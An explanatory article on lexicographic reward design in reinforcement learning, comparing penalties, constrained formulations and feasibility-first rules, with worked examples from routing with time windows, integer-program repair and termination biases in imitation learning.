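# Lexicographic reward design in reinforcement learning: putting constraints before the objective

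## What it means to put feasibility before the objective

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. After each decision it receives a number, the reward, and learns to collect as much reward as it can. Many tasks combine a rule that must hold with a quantity that should be as good as possible once the rule holds. For example, a parcel has to arrive without an accident and, provided it does, should arrive soon. Lexicographic reward design is the attempt to build this ranking into the reward. The name refers to dictionary order, which sorts words by their first letter and uses the second letter only when the first letters match.

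### Agents, returns and failures

In a robot that carries parcels from a mail room to the offices of one building, the agent is the program that makes the decisions. Its state is the information it acts on, such as the robot's position and whether it holds a parcel. An action is one thing it can do next, such as rolling forward or waiting. Its policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, sometimes with a random element. An episode is one trip, starting at the mail room and lasting until something ends it. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) formally defines the agent's goal as choosing the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards.

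That sum is the return. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, write it as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks each reward more the later it comes. Suppose the robot earns 10 points on delivery and nothing otherwise, with γ = 0.9. A delivery on the third step has a return of 0.9² × 10 = 8.1, and one on the fifth step has a return of about 6.6, so discounting alone favors faster delivery. The value function gives the average return from each state under a given policy. If the robot starts from some corner and delivers on the third step nine times in ten, but otherwise falls down a staircase and earns nothing, the value of that corner is 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29.

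A robot that always arrives, but one step later, has a value of 0.9³ × 10, which is also 7.29. Under this reward, a one-in-ten chance of falling down the stairs lowers the value by as much as a one-step delay.

An outcome is feasible if it satisfies every hard constraint of the task. Here, that means the parcel arrives and the robot stays off the stairs. The usual first remedy for infeasible outcomes is a penalty, a negative reward for breaking a constraint. The foot of the staircase is also a dead end, a state from which the agent cannot reach the goal whatever it does. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) includes a robot in a building with staircases among its examples, and extends planning theory to cases where no policy is sure to avoid dead ends. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) defines the lexicographic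 order on lists of numbers, in which the first entry where two lists differ alone determines their order.

### Three ways to write the same problem

Let the cost of a policy be the average length of a trip in minutes, and its risk the probability that the trip ends in a fall. Shakerinava and colleagues set three formulations side by side:

- minimise cost + w × risk, for some fixed weight w;
- minimise cost among the policies whose risk is at most some limit d;
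- minimise risk, and among the policies with the lowest risk minimise cost.

The first is a scalarisation because it combines two criteria into one number. The second, applied to sequential decisions, is a constrained Markov decision process. The general definition in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) allows several costs, each with its own limit. The third is lexicographic and has no weight or limit to set.

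These three formulations express different preferences, as four invented routes for the robot show. The last column uses a weight of 500, so a guaranteed fall counts as much as 500 minutes.

| Route | Cost (minutes) | Risk | Cost + 500 × risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past the stairs, fast | 10 | 10% | 60 |
| Past the stairs, slowly | 19 | 5% | 44 |
| Side corridor | 20 | 1% | 25 |
| Around the courtyard | 40 | 0% | 40 |

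The weighted sum selects the side corridor. With a risk limit of 5%, the constrained problem selects the slow route past the stairs, which takes a minute less than the side corridor and is just within the limit. The lexicographic problem selects the courtyard because no other route has zero risk, even though the courtyard takes twice as long as the side corridor.

Changing the weight doesn't remove the disagreement. The fast route past the stairs wins at weights below about 111, the side corridor wins between 111 and 2,000, and the courtyard wins above 2,000. The slow route never wins, because it needs a weight above 180 to beat the fast route and a weight below 25 to beat the side corridor. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives a continuous example of the same failure. The problem is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε, with ε between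 0 and 1. The solution is the point where sin x equals ε. But the penalised function cos x + c sin x is concave, so its minimum always lies at an end of the interval. If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, which violates the constraint. If c is above 1, it is at 0, which over-satisfies the constraint and makes cos x as large as possible. No choice of c gives the right point. In general, a weighted sum reaches only those trade-offs that lie on the convex envelope of the possible ones, roughly the points that a taut string around them would touch.

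The weighted sum may have made the better choice in the table, since one extra minute prevents four falls in a hundred trips. That would be a reason to set a limit stricter than 5%, which whoever set the limit can debate openly. Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties for soft preferences but object to using them for requirements that are supposed to be non-negotiable, because lowering a coefficient relaxes such a requirement while looking like routine tuning.

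The optimal solution to a constrained problem sometimes requires choosing at random between policies. If the robot picks its route at random before it sets out, taking the fast route with probability 4/9 and the side corridor otherwise, its risk is exactly 5%. Its average time is then about 15.6 minutes, which is shorter than any single route within the risk limit. Geibel and Wysotzki still consider only deterministic policies, partly because they want the agent's behaviour to be predictable.

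Their own experiment shows how the choice of formulation affects the learned policy. An agent moves on a six-by-six grid. Eleven squares along two edges are error states, which end the episode; one goal lies close to them and another in the opposite corner. Each move goes astray with probability 0.21, reaching a goal gives a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. The risk must stay below 0.13 from every starting square. A policy that maximises value alone has a mean value of 0.46, but its risk exceeds the limit from two squares. The minimum-risk policy stays within the limit everywhere. Its mean value is lower, at 0.442, in part because it sends the agent to the more distant goal from squares near the dangerous edges. The algorithm starts from the minimum-risk policy and gradually increases the weight on value until the risk from some square exceeds the limit. It stopped at a weight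 of 0.64, with a policy between these two.

Geibel and Wysotzki also show that, when risk and reward share a discount factor, weighting value by ξ against risk yields the same best policies as a penalty of 1/ξ for entering an error state. A weight of 0.64 corresponds to a penalty of about 1.56. That penalty could not have been worked out from the limit of 0.13 alone, which is why choosing penalties by hand is difficult in practice. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of a neural network that had to have at least half its parameters set to zero. The search for a suitable coefficient took seven training runs.

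A limit on an average can still allow severe violations in single episodes. Suppose the robot may spend an average of one minute per trip in a forbidden zone. A policy that stays out of the zone on 99 trips and spends 100 minutes there on the hundredth complies. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that its safety guarantee covers expected cost and that single episodes can exceed the limit. *SteinGate* (2026) treats this as a defect for safety-critical uses, because many safe runs can offset a rare catastrophe in the average, and instead uses a measure that gives more weight to the worst episodes.

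The lexicographic formulation needs no limit on risk, and it still has a solution when zero risk is impossible. If the courtyard route carried a risk of 0.1%, a limit of zero would rule out every policy, but the courtyard would still be the lexicographic solution. However, the formulation also means that any reduction in risk, however small, justifies any delay. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that this ordering suits only objectives that must not be traded off, and that such cases may be uncommon in practice.

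### The feasibility rule in evolutionary computation

Engineers had been ranking feasibility first for some time in evolutionary computation, a family of search methods that keep a population of candidate solutions, select the better ones and recombine or mutate them to make the next generation. Powell and Skolnick (1993), in *Using Genetic Algorithms in Engineering Design Optimization with Non-Linear Constraints*, used a rule that any feasible candidate beats any infeasible one. Michalewicz, in *Genetic Algorithms, Numerical Optimization, and Constraints*, describes their method as an ordinary penalty plus a term that raises the scores of infeasible candidates until none beats the worst feasible one (lower scores are better). Accounts differ on whether the objective still counts in an infeasible candidate's score. It does in Michalewicz's formula, but the version that Coello Coello (2002)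 prints counts only the constraint violation.

In *An Efficient Constraint Handling Method for Genetic Algorithms* (a preprint of an article published in 2000), Deb (1998) interprets the older method as Michalewicz does, but removes the objective from comparisons between infeasible candidates. Tournament selection draws two candidates at random and keeps the better one. A feasible candidate beats an infeasible one. If both are feasible, the one with the better objective wins. If neither is, the one with the smaller total constraint violation wins.

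The rule needs no penalty weight, because a weight sets how much improvement in the objective offsets a given violation, and none of these comparisons uses both quantities. Deb can still write the rule as a score to minimise. A feasible candidate's score is its objective, and an infeasible candidate's score is its total violation plus the objective of the worst feasible candidate in the current population. The constraints still need a common scale, so Deb normalises them, which means they are still weighted against one another.

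Deb's tests on the design of a welded beam show that a penalty weight can cause problems whether it is small or large. With a small penalty, 13 of 50 runs found no feasible design. With large penalties, every run found one, but the search tended to settle near the first feasible design it met, and in most cases ended more than 50% above the best known cost.

Leaving the objective out of infeasible candidates' scores matters most when feasible candidates are rare. On a test problem whose feasible region fills about 0.7% of the search space, Powell and Skolnick's method with a penalty weight of 1 failed to find a feasible point in 11 of 50 runs, while Deb's method found one in every run. In one failed run, the population had gathered at an infeasible point with an excellent objective value. Ranking feasible candidates above infeasible ones has no effect until the population contains a feasible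 member, and until then a good objective value can keep the search at an infeasible point. Michalewicz saw something similar on a harder problem, where Powell and Skolnick's method settled at infeasible points with a value near 2,101, although the true minimum is about 7,049. Deb's method came within 0.15% of that minimum, but it also used different search operators and added measures to keep the population diverse, so the improvement can't be attributed to the ranking rule alone.

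Farmani and Wright (2003) argue in *Self-Adaptive Fitness Formulation for Constrained Optimization* that in heavily constrained problems, ranking every infeasible candidate below every feasible one may put too little pressure on the search to approach the optimum. The best solutions often lie on the edge of the feasible region, and a candidate slightly outside it may be closer to them than a mediocre one well inside. Their method therefore keeps slightly infeasible candidates with good objective values in the search.

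### Why a reinforcement learning agent cannot simply adopt the rule

Deb's tournament compares two candidates' scores only to see which is lower, so doubling every score or squaring the positive ones would not change the winners. The rule also needs a population of candidates, and Deb notes that methods that improve a single point at a time cannot use it. A standard reinforcement learning agent has no tournament and receives rewards one by one. It adds them over time and averages them over random outcomes, and both results depend on the size of the rewards.

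The first problem is that averaging can favour a dangerous route even when every fall scores below every success. Suppose we score each of the robot's trips as Deb would. A successful trip scores minus its length in minutes, and the longest allowed trip lasts 60 minutes, so a fall scores −61, just below the worst success. An upper-bound offset uses the same idea. It is a constant, at least as large as the spread of the objective, that separates feasible from infeasible outcomes. If successful trips take the times in the table, the fast route past the stairs averages 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−61) = −15.1, while the courtyard averages −40. An agent that maximises the average therefore learns the route past the stairs, the most dangerous of the four.

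Adding rewards over time causes a separate problem, even when nothing is random. Suppose the robot earns 2 points on each of 20 steps along a passage and then falls, for a penalty of 100. Without discounting, the return is −60. With a discount factor of 0.9, the steps are worth about 17.6 and the penalty, which comes after them, subtracts only about 12.2. The return is then about 5.4, so the trip that ends in a fall scores higher than staying in the mail room, which earns 0.

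The tournament could instead compare the risks of whole policies directly. The agent would then have to estimate each risk from a finite number of trips, and two estimates are seldom exactly equal. Because cost is used only to break ties, it would rarely affect the choice unless the designer allowed some slack, meaning a small loss in safety for the sake of speed.

The other option is a larger penalty. With the four routes, a fall must score below −2,020 for the courtyard to have the best average. If a fifth route took 20 minutes and had a one-in-ten-thousand risk of a fall, the score would have to be below about −200,000. Some penalty is large enough for any finite list of routes, but if risks can be arbitrarily small, there may be no single penalty that is large enough for all of them.

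## A routing problem with an upper bound added to every reward

A deterministic task has no small risks to average over, so one finite constant can rank every feasible outcome above every infeasible one. Route planning is often deterministic. In the travelling salesman problem with time windows, a vehicle leaves a depot, visits each customer once and returns. Each customer accepts visits only during a set period. The vehicle may arrive early and wait, but a late arrival makes the tour infeasible. The goal is to find the shortest feasible tour.

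Cappart, Moisan and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Reinforcement Learning and Constraint Programming for Combinatorial Optimization*, trained agents on this problem using an upper-bound offset, a large constant added to the reward at every step. Whether this one-line formula puts the constraints before the objective depends on what "upper bound" means when the objective is a distance, and on features of the problem that a designer can easily lose when applying the formula to another problem.

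### The reward and its two requirements

The agent builds a tour by choosing the next customer at each step. Its state consists of the customers still to visit, the vehicle's position and the current time. The objective part of the reward, R, is minus the distance travelled to the chosen customer.

An action mask removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses. Here, it removes customers the vehicle has already visited and customers it can no longer reach in time. The agent therefore cannot arrive late, but it can reach a dead end, where the episode stops because the tour is incomplete and no permitted customer remains. This may happen if the agent drives to a distant customer first and other customers' time windows close in the meantime.

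This mask checks only one step ahead. Removing every choice that leads to a dead end would require checking at each step whether some order of the remaining customers meets all their time windows. That problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves all large cases quickly. The agent therefore has to learn from the reward to avoid dead ends.

If the reward were only minus the distance travelled, the agent would learn to prefer dead ends to complete tours. Suppose the shortest complete tour has length 100, and another episode gets stuck after travelling 60. The dead end returns −60, which is higher than the complete tour's −100.

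Cappart and colleagues set two requirements. An episode with a worse solution must collect less reward than one with a better solution, and any infeasible episode must collect less than any feasible one. Their reward for each step is

ρ × (1 + |UB| + R),

where UB is an upper bound on the objective value for the problem at hand and ρ is a scaling factor.

The offset, 1 + |UB|, rewards progress because an episode that stops early misses the offsets of the steps it did not take. The absolute value keeps the offset positive when UB is negative, as it can be when the objective is minus a distance. Without it, a bound of −100 would give an offset of −99, every step would lower the agent's return, and the agent would do best by getting stuck quickly. The factor ρ brings the rewards closer to zero and, as long as it is positive, does not change any ranking.

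### How large the offset has to be

Write c for the offset 1 + |UB|. Let a feasible episode have n steps and an objective total of F, and let a dead end come after k steps with an objective total of D. Without discounting, the feasible episode returns ρ(nc + F) and the dead end returns ρ(kc + D). The feasible episode wins exactly when

(n − k)c > D − F.

The left side contains the offsets that the dead end missed, and the right side contains its advantage on the objective. ρ no longer appears. The hardest case is a dead end one step short of completion, where a single offset must exceed the whole advantage.

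Such near misses can come from early mistakes. In Cappart and colleagues' formulation, a customer whose window has closed drops off the list of remaining customers, so an agent that misses one customer on its second step can still serve all the others. On a 100-step tour, it then collects 99 of the 100 offsets.

Subtracting nc from both returns does not change how they compare. The feasible episode then scores F and the dead end scores D − (n − k)c, so the offset is equivalent to a penalty of c for every step left undone. Choosing the size of the offset is therefore the same problem as choosing the size of a penalty.

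If all the objective rewards are positive, such as profits, an upper bound is the right quantity. F is then at least zero and D is at most UB, so D − F is always less than 1 + UB. The bound must also cover partial totals, because an agent might collect more profit on its way to a dead end than any feasible solution yields.

The argument fails here because distances enter with a minus sign. Every objective total is then negative, so zero is a formally valid upper bound, but it doesn't limit how long a feasible tour can be. The table uses the earlier dead end, which is reached after a distance of 60 and is one step short, and assumes that no complete tour is longer than 200. A negative margin means that the dead end scores higher than the complete tour.

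| Value of \|UB\| | Offset per step | Margin of the best tour (length 100) | Margin of a poor tour (length 180) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −39 | −119 |
| 100, from the best tour | 101 | 61 | −19 |
| 200, from the longest tour | 201 | 161 | 81 |

With a bound of zero, even the best tour scores below a dead end. A value of 100 is the tightest upper bound on the objective, since no feasible tour does better than −100. It puts the best tour above every dead end, but the poor feasible tour still scores 19 below the dead end, which violates the second requirement.

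That error would not affect an agent that had already found the best tour, but it might affect one still in training, because its first feasible tours are likely to be poor. If those tours score below its near misses, the reward pushes the agent away from feasible tours just as it starts to find them.

The third row is safe for every feasible tour. A dead end's objective total is never above zero, so its advantage over a complete tour is never larger than that tour's length. In the 2021 published version of the paper, Cappart and colleagues suggest that the bound for the problem with time windows can be the maximum distance a complete tour can cover. Strictly, that number is the size of a lower bound on the objective. A designer who took "upper bound" literally and set UB to zero would get a reward that favors failure.

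### What else the order depends on

The derivation assumes that all feasible episodes have the same number of steps. This holds for complete tours of the same customers, so their total offsets are equal and their returns differ only by distance. It fails if the vehicle can make an optional stop at a charging station. With an offset of 201, a needless stop that adds 50 to the distance raises the return by 151, so an agent maximizing return would prefer the longer tour.

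The offset also relies on the mask, which ensures that every infeasible episode ends early and so collects fewer offsets. Without the mask, an agent could visit a customer after closing time, still complete all n steps and collect every offset. That late tour would then score higher than any longer tour that was on time.

Discounting weakens the offset in later steps, where it matters most. With a discount factor of 0.99, a common choice in reinforcement learning, the offset of the hundredth step keeps only 37% of its weight. Suppose the poor tour of length 180 takes 100 steps and a dead end comes after 99 steps and a distance of 60, with the distance spread evenly over the steps in both cases. With an offset of 201 and no discounting, the tour scores 81 higher. With discounting, the tour's extra offset is worth about 74.3, but the dead end's advantage in distance is worth about 75.9, so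 the dead end scores slightly higher. Cappart and colleagues left discounting out because they considered every decision in the problem equally important. Anyone who reuses their reward with a standard discount factor loses the guarantee.

The last difficulty is that an offset large enough to protect every feasible tour can make differences between those tours hard to learn. Cappart and colleagues placed their customers on a 100 by 100 grid and gave the longest possible leg as 144 (the exact diagonal is 141.4), so a simple upper bound for a tour of 100 legs is 14,400. With the value they used, ρ = 0.001, the offset is 14.4 per step, while the length of a leg changes the reward by at most 0.144.

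A complete tour collects about 1,440 in offsets. If two tours differ in length by 10, their returns differ by 0.01, or about one part in 144,000. A computer can store this difference, but a neural network's estimates contain errors, and a 0.1% error in a value of 1,440 is ten times the largest effect of a single leg. Changing ρ doesn't help because it scales the offset and the distances by the same factor.

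These figures may somewhat overstate the problem. At any point in a tour, all the choices that lead to a feasible finish have the same number of offsets remaining. A network could learn this common part and compare the choices by the rest of their value. A tighter bound would also help, but finding one requires knowledge of the particular instance, which isn't needed to multiply the longest leg by the number of legs.

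### What the trained agents achieved

Cappart and colleagues generated random instances that were guaranteed to have a solution. They drew a random order of the customers, built the time windows around it and hid the order from every solver. Each model trained for up to 48 hours, and each method then had an hour to solve each of 100 new instances.

The researchers trained two kinds of agent. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the total reward that will follow each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the probabilities of the actions directly. The researchers tested both agents alone and inside a constraint programming solver, a program that searches systematically for solutions, uses the constraints to discard choices that cannot work, and backtracks when no valid choice remains. The table gives the results with 50 cities;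 the methods that combined an agent with the solver stored the network's predictions for reuse.

| Method | How it looks for a tour | Instances solved (of 100) | Proved optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN alone | One pass, always taking the highest estimate | 0 | 0 |
| PPO alone | Keeps up to 64 partial tours in play | 100 | 0 |
| Solver with a nearest-customer rule | Backtracking search | 99 | 99 |
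| Solver with DQN | Backtracking search | 100 | 100 |
| Solver with PPO | Repeated randomised searches | 100 | 99 |

A standard constraint programming model and OR-Tools, Google's optimisation software, found no feasible tour for any of these instances. Every method solved all the instances with 20 cities.

DQN alone got stuck on every instance with 50 cities, although its reward was meant to rank every complete tour above every dead end. Even a correct ranking doesn't guarantee that the agent will complete a tour, because in a single pass it can't undo a bad choice. If each choice had an independent 90% chance of being safe, an agent would get through 50 choices about once in 200 attempts. The trained network was still useful, because the solver found a tour for every instance when it used the same kind of estimates and could backtrack.

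For the same reason, the contrast between DQN and PPO is weak evidence of which algorithm learned more from the reward. PPO could keep 64 partial tours and drop those that got stuck, while DQN had one attempt.

Inside the solver, feasibility no longer depends on the reward, because the solver enforces the constraints itself. After finding a feasible tour, it searches only for shorter ones, so the last tour it finds is optimal once it has exhausted the possibilities. The network's estimates affect only the order in which the solver tries the customers, so a badly chosen offset could slow the search but not make the solver return an infeasible tour.

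The learned estimates made almost no difference with 50 cities but a large one with 100. This comparison uses two versions of the same search. One starts with the choices the network rates highest and gradually allows more departures from them, while the other starts with the nearest customer. With 50 cities, the network version solved 100 instances and the nearest-customer version solved 99. With 100 cities, they solved 100 and 0. At this larger size, reusing stored predictions also helped the solver that combined DQN with branch and bound, a standard backtracking search. It cut the average time per choice from 34 milliseconds to 0.16 and raised the number of optimality proofs from 52 to 91.

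Cappart and colleagues did not report results for an agent trained without the offset or with a smaller one, so these comparisons don't show how much of the success the offset explains. For this problem, they also reported the numbers of solved instances and proofs but not the lengths of the tours that the agents found alone, so the loss of resolution could be serious without showing up in the results.

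Distance may also have mattered little in these instances. Two random points on the grid are about 52 apart on average, while consecutive customers in the hidden order have windows that open about 57 time units apart. The windows last 50 units on average. Customers far apart in that order can rarely swap places, so there were probably few feasible tours, and most of the task was finding one.

### Penalising the dead end directly

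Since adding an offset to every step is equivalent to penalizing the steps left undone, a designer can also penalize only failed episodes. Marty, Rousseau and Cappart (2023), in *Learning a Generic Value-Selection Heuristic Inside a Constraint Programming Solver*, gave infeasible episodes a final reward of −1 and feasible ones 0. They also wanted to give the agent information before the end of an episode. In their earlier design, the agent trained outside the solver and could not use what the solver deduced from the constraints along the way.

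The new reward uses those deductions. The solver keeps a list of values that the final cost may still take, and each choice can remove some of them. In a minimisation problem, the agent gains reward for each high cost the solver removes from the top of the list and loses reward for each low cost it removes from the bottom. Marty and colleagues divide the difference by the list's original length. In graph colouring, where linked points must have different colours and the aim is to use as few colours as possible, this made training steadier than a reward given only at the end.

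However, the final −1 is too small to guarantee the order. Suppose the cost can initially be anything from 1 to 100. A feasible solution that costs 81 has removed 80 lower values and 19 higher ones, for a return of −0.61. A dead end that has removed 50 high values and no low ones returns 0.50 − 1 = −0.50, which is better. The intermediate rewards can add up to anything between about −1 and +1, so ruling this out would require a penalty of 2.

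Marty and colleagues' experiments hardly test the point. Two of their three problems were maximum cut (dividing the points of a network into two groups with as many links between them as possible) and maximum independent set (finding the largest set of points with no links among them). Any partial solution to either problem can be completed, so the penalty never applies. More recently, Yin, Cappart and Pesant (2025) used potential-based shaping in *Shaping Reward Signals in Reinforcement Learning Using Constraint Programming*. This method adds intermediate rewards and, under some conditions, leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

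In *Heuristics for Combinatorial Optimization via Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, Davidovich, Shtern and colleagues (2026) supply the proof that the earlier designs lacked. Their reward, first published in December 2025, keeps the ordinary objective reward on every step and gives −M, for a sufficiently large M, on the step that makes completion impossible. After that step the agent earns nothing more. They prove that, under certain conditions, the best return from the start equals the value of the best feasible solution, and an agent that always follows the optimal values finds such a solution.

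One condition is that when feasible solutions differ in length, each can be extended to the maximum length without making the objective worse. In a shortest-path problem, for example, the agent can wait at its destination without changing the objective, so a path with fewer steps is at no disadvantage. Another condition is that all partial solutions that can no longer become feasible count as one state. Rewards are not discounted, as in Cappart and colleagues' work.

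For the ordinary travelling salesman problem, Davidovich and colleagues suggest setting M to the sum of all the distances between cities. With 100 random cities on the grid above, this is roughly 500,000, far more than the 14,400 that would be enough. But successful tours never incur the penalty, so the return of each is minus its length. A difference of 10 between two tours of about 5,000 is therefore one part in 500 instead of one part in 144,000. The network still has to represent a large drop in value wherever a safe choice lies next to a fatal one.

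A second theorem covers agents whose value estimates are only approximately right. If the errors are small enough, always taking the action with the highest estimated value gives a feasible solution, and its shortfall from the optimum is at most proportional to the error times the maximum number of steps. Errors that small may be hard to achieve in a large problem. The DQN agent's results with 50 cities show how completely a greedy agent can fail when its estimates are not accurate enough, although that agent used a different reward from the one in the theorem.

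Time windows also make it NP-hard to check whether a partial solution is still viable, a check that a perfect mask would require too. A program can do this check easily in the problems Davidovich and colleagues work through, which are knapsack problems, the ordinary travelling salesman problem and shortest paths. With time windows, a designer could instead apply the penalty M when the agent actually gets stuck. Any M above the length of the longest tour would still put the returns in the correct order, but the penalty might come dozens of steps after the mistake, and the agent would have to learn which choice had caused it.

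### Repairing an infeasible solution

All of these rewards are designed for agents that build a solution from nothing. *RL-SPH* (Lee and Kim, 2026) describes a method, first released in 2024, that starts from a complete solution and repairs it. The method handles integer linear programs, in which the variables are whole numbers and the constraints and objective are linear. At each step the agent can raise or lower a small selection of variables by one. An infeasible solution here can be nearly right or badly wrong, and the reward can reflect the difference.

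The first phase lasts until the agent finds a feasible solution. In this phase, the agent loses a point for every variable outside its permitted range and gains or loses reward according to the change in the total constraint violation. An improvement in the objective earns a bonus only if the same step reduces the violation and keeps every variable in range. In the second phase, the agent earns rewards for feasible solutions that beat the best one so far.

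The bonus rule gives feasibility priority, but not strict lexicographic priority, because the objective can still affect which of two repairs the agent prefers. Lee and Kim divide the change in violation by the square root of the number of variables the agent may alter. In a problem with 3,000 variables, that square root is about 4.9. A step that reduces the violation by 1 and earns an objective bonus of 3 therefore scores about 3.2, while a step that reduces the violation by 10 without improving the objective scores about 2.0.

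Lee and Kim also prove that if every step reduces the violation and keeps the variables in range, the agent reaches a feasible solution in a finite number of steps. The possible violations are discrete, so each reduction has a minimum size and the total must eventually reach zero. The proof does not establish that an agent trained on the reward will behave that way, or that an improving step is always available. In their tests, the trained agents met the condition in 95.2% of trajectories on average.

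The method found a feasible solution for every test instance on five benchmarks. DiffILO, which was trained with a weighted penalty for violations, found no feasible solutions for set covering or combinatorial auctions, two of the three benchmarks on which Lee and Kim compared the methods. Lee and Kim attribute this to the objective outweighing the constraints in DiffILO's training. That is plausible, but DiffILO's developers had reported average feasible ratios of 50.8% and 99.4% on the same two types of problem, so the result probably also depends on the instances or how feasibility was measured.

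Lee and Kim's experiments show how much the rest of the method matters. When they randomly chose which variables to change instead of favouring those in violated constraints, the agent found no feasible solution to any combinatorial auction within 100 seconds. It also found none when they removed three components of the neural network and left the reward unchanged. A collection of simple rounding heuristics, which involve no learning, matched the full method by finding feasible solutions to 100% of instances on all five benchmarks, though the solutions were usually worse.

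Changing a variable can bring a penalty, so an agent could avoid penalties by leaving the solution as it was. Lee and Kim therefore add a term that subtracts 100 points from the reward for a step that changes nothing. They calculate that the penalty for variables outside their range could exceed this only in a problem with more than 10¹⁵ variables. Their calculation leaves out the penalty for worsening the constraints, which has no such limit, so a sufficiently bad move can still be penalized more than leaving the solution unchanged.

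## Agents that end the episode early or refuse to finish it

The routing reward adds the same constant to every step, which is harmless because every complete tour has the same number of steps. In most tasks, however, the agent's choices affect how long the episode lasts. The parcel robot can prolong a trip by moving slowly, or end it at once by driving down the stairs. A constant added to each step then changes which behaviour is best. It can create a termination incentive, a reason unrelated to the task to end an episode early or prolong it.

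### The sign of the reward per step

An agent collects no reward after an episode ends, so it gains by stopping early if its remaining rewards would be negative and loses if they would be positive. The absolute value in the routing reward prevents the gain from stopping early.

Suppose the robot loses 1 point per step, to make it hurry, and another 20 if it falls. The office is 50 steps away, so a delivery returns −50. Driving straight down the stairs takes one step and returns −1 − 20 = −21. The agent therefore does best by crashing at once, and delivering becomes the better choice only if the penalty for a fall is above 49.

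That threshold applies only if the agent already follows the 50-step route. Early in training, it may wander for 500 steps before it reaches the office. With a penalty of 60, falling on the first step returns −61, which is far better than −500. An agent that learns to fall at this stage may never discover the 50-step route.

If the sign is reversed, the robot gains 1 point per step and a bonus of 10 on delivery. Delivering in 50 steps returns 60, while going 1,000 steps without delivering returns 1,000, so the bonus would have to exceed 950 to make delivery the better choice. Discounting can reduce the bonus needed. With a discount factor of 0.99, the steps after the delivery are worth at most 99 at the moment of delivery, so any bonus above 99 is enough. With a factor of 0.999, the bonus would have to exceed 999.

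The same calculation applies to a published reward. In *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a car-like robot to manoeuvre out of narrow dead ends. The robot receives 500 for reaching the goal and loses 100 for a collision or 500 for a crash. At every step it also receives a reward for its speed, its turning rate and its speed towards the goal. The reward for speed towards the goal roughly cancels over any loop, since the robot loses on the way back what it gained on the way out. The rewards for speed and turning rate are never negative, so the robot can keep collecting them by driving around without reaching the goal.

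Given the robot's speed and steering limits, those two terms add up to at most about 4.6 per step. Xiong and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, which makes endless shuttling back and forth worth at most about 454, so the goal reward of 500 is only just enough. With a discount factor of 0.995, the limit would be about 912, and without discounting, a 500-step episode of shuttling could collect about 2,300.

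### Survival and termination bias in imitation learning

The clearest examples of these behaviors come from imitation learning, where the sign of the reward can be an unintended result of the formula. In adversarial imitation learning, a network called the discriminator estimates the probability D that an action came from an expert's demonstrations rather than from the agent. Two common rewards both increase with D, so the agent earns more when its actions pass for the expert's, but −log(1 − D) is never negative and log D is never positive.

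*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) uses a task with three states to show that a positive reward can lead an agent to delay finishing. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. A looping agent goes back to the first state once before finishing. With the positive reward and an ideal discriminator, the first move earns about 0.30, the final move 0.48 and the move back roughly nothing. At a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's path returns about 0.77 and the looping path about 1.06, so the agent earns more by looping than by copying the expert.

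The same bias can inflate an algorithm's score. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5, so that every step earned the same positive reward and the demonstrations had no effect. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls, the agent still scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score. It had learned to stay upright because that prolonged the episode.

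Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, calculate when an agent gets more reward by looping than by finishing. Suppose a perfect discriminator gives R for each expert action and 0 for any other. One step from the goal, the agent can finish and collect R, or it can make a wrong move and then alternate between right and wrong moves forever, for a discounted return of γR/(1 − γ²). The second return is larger whenever the discount factor γ is above about 0.618, and in practice γ is nearly always higher than that.

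They then trained agents in five small grid worlds. In Empty and DoorKey, only reaching the goal ends the episode. In the other three, the episode can also end in failure. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as a success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent must open the red door before the blue one, and opening the blue door ends the episode either way. In DistShift, touching lava ends the episode. The table shows the share of successful episodes.

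| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Constant negative, no demonstrations | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Always negative | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Learned value for the ending | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Either sign | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

Agents trained with the positive reward almost never finished the task, and their episodes ran to the time limit. Agents trained with the constant negative reward solved Empty every time without any demonstrations, because reaching the goal was the only way to end the episode early. They never solved RedBlueDoors.

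The last row uses log D − log(1 − D), which Jena and colleagues call neutral because it can take either sign. Their argument that it removes both biases again assumes a perfect discriminator. Kostrikov and colleagues had already found that the same formula is biased early in training, when the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent from the expert. Most rewards are then negative, so agents commonly learn to end the episode. Jena and colleagues tested no survival tasks such as Hopper, where this bias would do the most harm. The neutral reward's lead over the always-negative reward is also modest, given that it is based on 60 test episodes from three training runs.

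*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes a diagnostic test for this problem. The agent can move back and forth between two states for up to ten steps, or move to a third state and end the episode. Every reward is +1 in the EarlyTerm+ task, so the agent should keep the episode going, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should end it early. Freire and colleagues ran each algorithm 15 times, with demonstrations from an optimal expert.

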